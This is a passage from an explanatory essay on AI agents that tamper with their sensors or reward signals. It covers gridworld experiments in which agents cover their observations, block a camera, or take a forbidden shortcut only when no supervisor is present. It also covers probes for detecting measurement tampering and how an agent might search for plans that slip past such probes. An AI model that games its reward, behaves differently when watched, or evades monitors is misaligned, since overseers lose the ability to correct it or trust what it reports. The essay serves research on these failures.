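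He takes two difficulties from Demski. The first is that no real person can judge the agent's plans, because even a human considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI would state its plans in the terms of a model that people cannot read. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may be wrong. A system that learns from examples of human approval can misread them, just as it can misread examples of bridges. The second difficulty is that the overseer may not be competent to judge a plan. If an AI that designs new technology considers an idea that its overseer has never heard of, a faithful copy of her judgment does not cover it. She also cannot disapprove of tampering that she does not recognize, so a plan to tamper with the vault's camera might pass if nobody could follow it.

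Christiano suggested ways around both problems, but Byrnes doubts that they would work very well. He cites human pride as evidence that the basic idea can work. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, because the Hugh he imagines while planning the trick is already appalled. Byrnes concedes that Alex might go ahead anyway if other motives were stronger. A commenter objected that if the imagined Hugh drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects him. Byrnes replied that the post describes a mechanism he wants to understand, not a plan for aligning an AI.

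*Value learners & wireheading* suggests another way to remove the agent's incentive to manipulate people. Its example is an AI that flags every 9 in a set of handwritten digits and updates its utility function on feedback from people. As a test, the post imagines a magic button that rewrites human brains. The AI might gain by pressing it if it plans with the utility function it expects to have later. The post suggests having the AI predict its future updates with a model in which its actions cannot influence them. The model does not have to be accurate, because its purpose is to leave the AI nothing to gain from changing the feedback. This repair does not affect what the AI has already learned, so an AI that values the label itself would still try to obtain it.

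### Goals that form before the agent understands its training

If an agent must understand its labelers before it can value what they do, it might be safe to let its goal form earlier. Turner made this argument about reward. In an extreme case he gave in his exchange with Demski, an AI that already cares about diamonds finds out how its training works and sets its learning rate to zero before the next update, so no later feedback can make it care about the training process. Demski accepted that fixing some things early might prevent failures of this kind, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing it. One candidate is Arbital's suggestion that, once the AI has learned "strawberry" well enough, the designer should stop the concept from becoming more complicated.

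This reply relies on the agent not understanding the labeling process, which may not last. The forum post *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* (2018) says that designers who teach by example are in a sense hoping that the AI isn't smart enough to find the true explanation of the examples, "which is that humans picked them". Language models may already be smart enough to find it when their training on human feedback begins, as Turner now accepts in the case of reward.

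The reply also conflicts with an advantage that Demski saw in learning from model states. When the world model changes, his bridge-builder retrains its classifier on the original examples. The new model may include the labelers in detail, so the classifier could learn the labeling hypothesis even if it couldn't the first time. A designer could forbid the retraining, but the agent would then need another way to carry its goal into the new model, such as de Blanc's maps. A goal that no longer responds to labels would also keep any mistake it already had, as with the agent that avoided its user and went on collecting rocks.

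## How do trained systems that score internal states behave?

The arguments so far mostly concern idealized or imaginary agents. Researchers have also trained agents in small worlds where falsifying an observation benefits the agent, and have built larger systems that choose actions by scoring the states of a learned model. Other experiments test whether people can read a fact, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, from inside a network trained only to predict measurements.

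### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) adapts the delusion box to a small simulated garden. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep walking. Its reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. One square holds a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered. A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, counts the plants that are actually watered.

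Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants, so they earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. Ring and Orseau predicted this behavior for a reinforcement learner, although these agents learned by trial and error and did not follow the planning rule. The behavior is also compatible with Turner's account, in which training strengthens whatever actions came before reward. The result shows that training can reinforce sensor tampering once an agent has happened to try it, but not that the agent values reward. Leike and colleagues concede that the test may seem unfair, because the agent has no information that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious sprinkler system.

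Those agents are now outdated. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in the same garden, shown as a grid of text characters, in 50-step episodes.

| Model | Observed reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
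| Estimated maximum | about 55 | about 15 |

Three of the models had higher observed reward than true performance, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the models had no training in the garden, and their prompts listed the available actions without mentioning a goal or a reward. A model that stepped onto the bucket square by chance would also show a gap, and none of them came near the 55 points that full use of the bucket would bring. In another gridworld, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true performance from −9.06 to 21.96. Çağatan and Zhao still doubt that missing instructions are the main cause, because the Thinking version reached 48.42 without that instruction.

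They also used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models in worlds other than the garden. In one of these, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and a supervisor is present in half of all episodes. Crossing the square lowers the agent's observed reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30. Before training, the models showed no gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training, the largest model averaged about 40 points of observed reward and a hidden score of 25. Only unsupervised crossings can produce a difference, so an average gap of 15 means that the model took the shortcut in practically every unsupervised episode.

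Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were competent enough to find the shortcut at once and then stopped looking for alternatives. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. Turner had argued that real agents explore too little to discover every way of getting reward. In this experiment, too little exploration had the opposite effect, because the models failed to discover the safe route.

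### Blocking a camera to earn a real reward

*MONA* (2025) describes a second gridworld, Camera Dropbox, which separates the agent's score from its sensors. The agent has to push a block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent gets 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per step. If it first pushes one block in front of the camera, it can push the other into the hole undetected and then go back for the first. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the longer one takes 30. The intended route then earns the agent 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the longer one earns it 2 − 0.30 = 1.70.

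*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning produced camera-blocking behavior at a rate of 91.5 percent. The reward in the original design depends on where the blocks are, not on what the camera shows. An agent with a perfect world model and a utility function that counted blocks in the hole would also block the camera. It would do so to avoid being stopped, even though a false picture would not itself count as success. Hibbard's argument therefore doesn't cover sensors that people use to decide when to stop an agent.

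The remedy in these experiments, MONA, has the agent optimize over only a short horizon, so it gains nothing from blocking the camera now to score twice later. An overseer who considers long-term consequences adds approval for good steps. The method does not depend on modeled states. With an ideal overseer, the rate of camera-blocking fell to 0.0 percent. But according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the method approaches ordinary reinforcement learning if approval depends closely on the outcomes the agent achieves.

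### The reward predictor in a Dreamer agent

Neither gridworld tests an agent that scores the states of a model it has learned. The Dreamer agents do score such states. They learn a world model from video and then practice inside it. *Dr. Strategy* (2024), which builds on a model of this type, gives two equations for the agent's latent state s, a list of numbers that summarizes its situation:

sₜ = repr(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ)

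ŝₜ = dyn(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The first equation updates the state from the previous state, the last action a and the new image x. The second predicts the next state without an image, so the agent can imagine long sequences of actions. A reward predictor f(s) scores each imagined state so that the agent can choose among these sequences. It resembles the function U(s) in a model-based utility, except that f has to be learned instead of written by a designer.

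Suppose a designer fits f to the rewards the agent has received, by minimizing the squared error (f(s) − r)². If the agent was in the same latent state on many occasions, the prediction with the smallest total error is the average of the rewards it received there. In the ideal case, therefore,

f(s) = E[r | s]

If the reward comes from a camera, r is some function u(o) of the observation, so f(s) is the score that the camera can be expected to give in state s. For example, the cleaning robot might have 1,000 steps of experience with a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor:

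| State | Steps | Reward received | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, clear lens | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, clear lens | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty floor, taped lens | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The robot's model represents the floor under the taped camera as dirty, but the predictor still gives that state 1. When the robot plans, taping scores 0.95 and scrubbing 0.70, the same as if it had scored the images directly. A model that failed to distinguish taped lenses from clear ones would group all 500 dirty steps together, and the predictor would give them 0.2. But that model would predict images poorly, so training the world model makes this mistake less likely. A reward predictor fitted to received reward predicts the sensor's reading, and a better world model makes that prediction more accurate.

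*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces the newest Dreamer agent, Dreamer 4, which gets its rewards from a different source. Training first fits the world model to videos and recorded actions, then adds a policy and a reward model for particular tasks, and finally improves the policy inside the world model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field since updated to include Dreamer 4, the videos are 2,500 hours of people playing the game Minecraft, and the agent learns its reward functions from metadata that accompany the recordings.

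If the metadata record what happened in the game, Dreamer 4's reward model learns from actual events rather than readings the agent could have forged. This is closer to Demski's second bridge-builder, in which a classifier learns from labeled states of a world model. But the reward model's only input is latent states, which the agent computes from images, so a perfect fake gets the same score as the real thing. Recordings of ordinary play are unlikely to include many attempts to falsify what the player sees, so the data may not show which feature the reward should depend on.

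The third stage increases the risk from such gaps because it searches for behavior that raises the predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that this search can run without any new data from the real world. If the reward model overrates some unusual imagined state, nothing during this stage will correct the error.

### Planning toward a picture of the goal

A designer can avoid rewards altogether and show the agent a picture of what it should achieve. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model from Meta that controls a robot arm in this way. An encoder turns the camera's current image and a goal image into two representations, z and z_g. A predictor P then estimates what the representation will be after a sequence of T actions, given the position s of the arm. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

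‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner samples action sequences at random, narrows the search around the best ones, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new image.

Suppose the cleaning robot used such a planner, with representations of only three numbers, and its goal image had the representation (2, 0, 1).

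| Action | Predicted representation | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (0.5, 1, 1) | 2.5 |
| Scrub | (1.8, 0.1, 1) | 0.3 |
| Tape the goal picture over the lens | (2, 0, 1) | 0 |

Scrubbing leaves a small distance because the real floor never looks exactly like the photograph. The tape matches the photograph perfectly, so the planner chooses the tape even though it never receives a reward.

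This follows from the formula. If P predicts perfectly, the planner minimizes the distance between the encodings of a future image and the goal image, and both depend only on what a camera shows. The score is therefore an observation-based utility, although the planner computes it from internal representations. An accurate model protects the agent in Hibbard's design because it represents the forged image as forged, but here an accurate predictor lets the planner identify the forgery as a plan that will work. A weaker predictor that had never seen a covered lens might not predict the forgery's effect, and an arm that plans only a few movements ahead might not be able to carry it out.

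If somebody else held the goal picture in front of the lens, the distance would be 0 before the planner did anything, and moving the robot could not reduce it.

These conclusions come from the formula, not from experiments. A direct test would put a board showing the goal picture within the arm's reach and record whether the arm moves the object or lifts the board. The gridworld agents that faced falsified observations, A2C and Rainbow, had no learned world model, so their failures are not a substitute for this test.

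Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a broader design in which cost modules score predicted states. One module computes a fixed "intrinsic cost", and a second learns to predict what that cost will be later. The agent plans to keep both low. The learned module has the same weakness as a reward predictor, because it forecasts whatever the fixed module computes. The design therefore depends on whether the fixed module measures the right thing in a learned representation, which is Hibbard's problem of specification. Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that the proposal does not explain how to write a cost that would make the agent treat people well.

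### Can people find the diamond inside the network?

To make a utility function depend on a fact, a designer needs a variable in the network that tracks that fact. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduces a test of this using four text datasets. Each has a fact to be determined and several measurements that can be wrong.

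The simplest collection uses short Python programs in which a vault is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands that may remove the diamond, add decoys or rewrite the measurement code. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shininess and description checks so that they always succeed. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

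Roger and colleagues first trained a network to predict the measurements. They then looked for a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, that would separate these fake positives from real ones. They had 5,000 simple programs in which positive measurements could be trusted, and 20,000 harder ones that came without the true answer. Of the harder ones, 40 percent were real positives and 10 percent were fake.

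The best method uses failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements find a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to recognize these inconsistent cases, then applied it to programs whose measurements all agreed. For a second method, they trained a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

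They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond programs, the two methods reached 0.93 and 0.91. The results on the other collections were weaker:

| Fact to be determined | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vault contains a diamond | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.93 and 0.91 for the two best probes |
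| An AI in a story really makes its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the accounts | The probe for botched tampering does best, but is far from perfect |
| A text meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten version has three properties | Two methods beat the simplest baselines but fall short of a probe trained on true answers |
| A program is correct | Whether it passes its tests | No method beats the simplest baselines |

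Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good the diamond result is, writing in one passage that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that some almost match it. They do show that the probes did about as well on kinds of command they had not seen in training, so the result does not depend on familiar tricks.

The scores also can't distinguish a probe that detects diamonds from one that detects tampering, because the evaluation left out programs in which the diamond was still there but tampering would have made a measurement positive without it. Roger and colleagues accept this because either kind of probe could remove an incentive to tamper. But a utility function has to tell the two apart. If a cleaning robot scrubs its floor and also tapes over its camera, the floor is clean even though the robot has tampered with a sensor.

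### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), other researchers trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and then looked for the correct answers in the models' internal states. The model's answer corresponds to the forged measurement. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often represented the model's knowledge independently of its final answer. So a simple probe can sometimes find the correct answer even when the model gives a false one.

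In this kind of test, it is easier to say what a probe has found when the researchers know the answers to the questions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that used logical consistency to look for knowledge, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Later work questioned whether the method found knowledge or just the most prominent feature in the network. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally describe how a system trained to answer questions can become a human simulator like the one in the vault example.

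Newer experiments use models trained to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by examining the model's internal activity and by methods that used only its text. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques were to write the opening words of an answer and let the model finish it, without examining its internal activity.

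*MechELK* (2026) measures how often internal readouts recover a model's knowledge when its answer is wrong or evasive. The method locates the parts of a network that seem to carry knowledge, changes them to check that they affect the answer, and then uses them to extract the knowledge. The paper reports success in 78.3 percent of these cases. That rate would be useful to an auditor, who can follow up a suspicious answer by other means. But a utility function that relied on the readout would be wrong in more than a fifth of such cases, and the agent would have no other check.

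*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of fitting an outside decoder to its activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reads out which answer a model recognizes, whereas most earlier probes only flagged possible deception. Either method would give a designer more information than a warning, but the designer would still have to know that the report stays accurate when the agent gains by making it false.

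### When an agent searches for ways past the probe

The diamond benchmark used a fixed set of programs, and Roger and colleagues stress that nothing in it was trying to evade detection. An agent whose utility came from a probe would search for the plans the probe scores highest, including any tampering the probe misses.

Their figures give a sense of how much this could matter. Aiming to let no more than 5 percent of fake positives through, they set a threshold that let through 3.8 percent. Suppose each tampering plan that an agent considers has a 3.8 percent chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.962ⁿ for n plans:

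| Tampering plans considered | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 100 | 98% |

One agent's plans would probably resemble each other, so the real chance might rise more slowly. But an agent that learned from each rejection could do better than this blind search. A probe that works well as a filter for plans nobody has selected can therefore still be a poor target for an agent that selects among thousands.

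A more direct attack changes the network's internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately optimized a model's activations against defenses of this kind. The probes then caught none of the harmful cases, though the model still behaved harmfully. The result shows that a network's activations can be changed to evade a probe, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would change them this way. Training that rewarded a network for a good readout would, however, push toward the same outcome.

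Another weakness of the best method on the diamond programs is that it learns from failed tampering, which will become rarer as an agent rewarded for positive measurements improves. Roger and colleagues expect such an agent's behavior to include very little inconsistent data. They suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent to tamper in a safer environment. Either would supply the missing examples, but a probe trained on them would still have to recognize the tricks of a more capable agent that had been rewarded for avoiding such failures.
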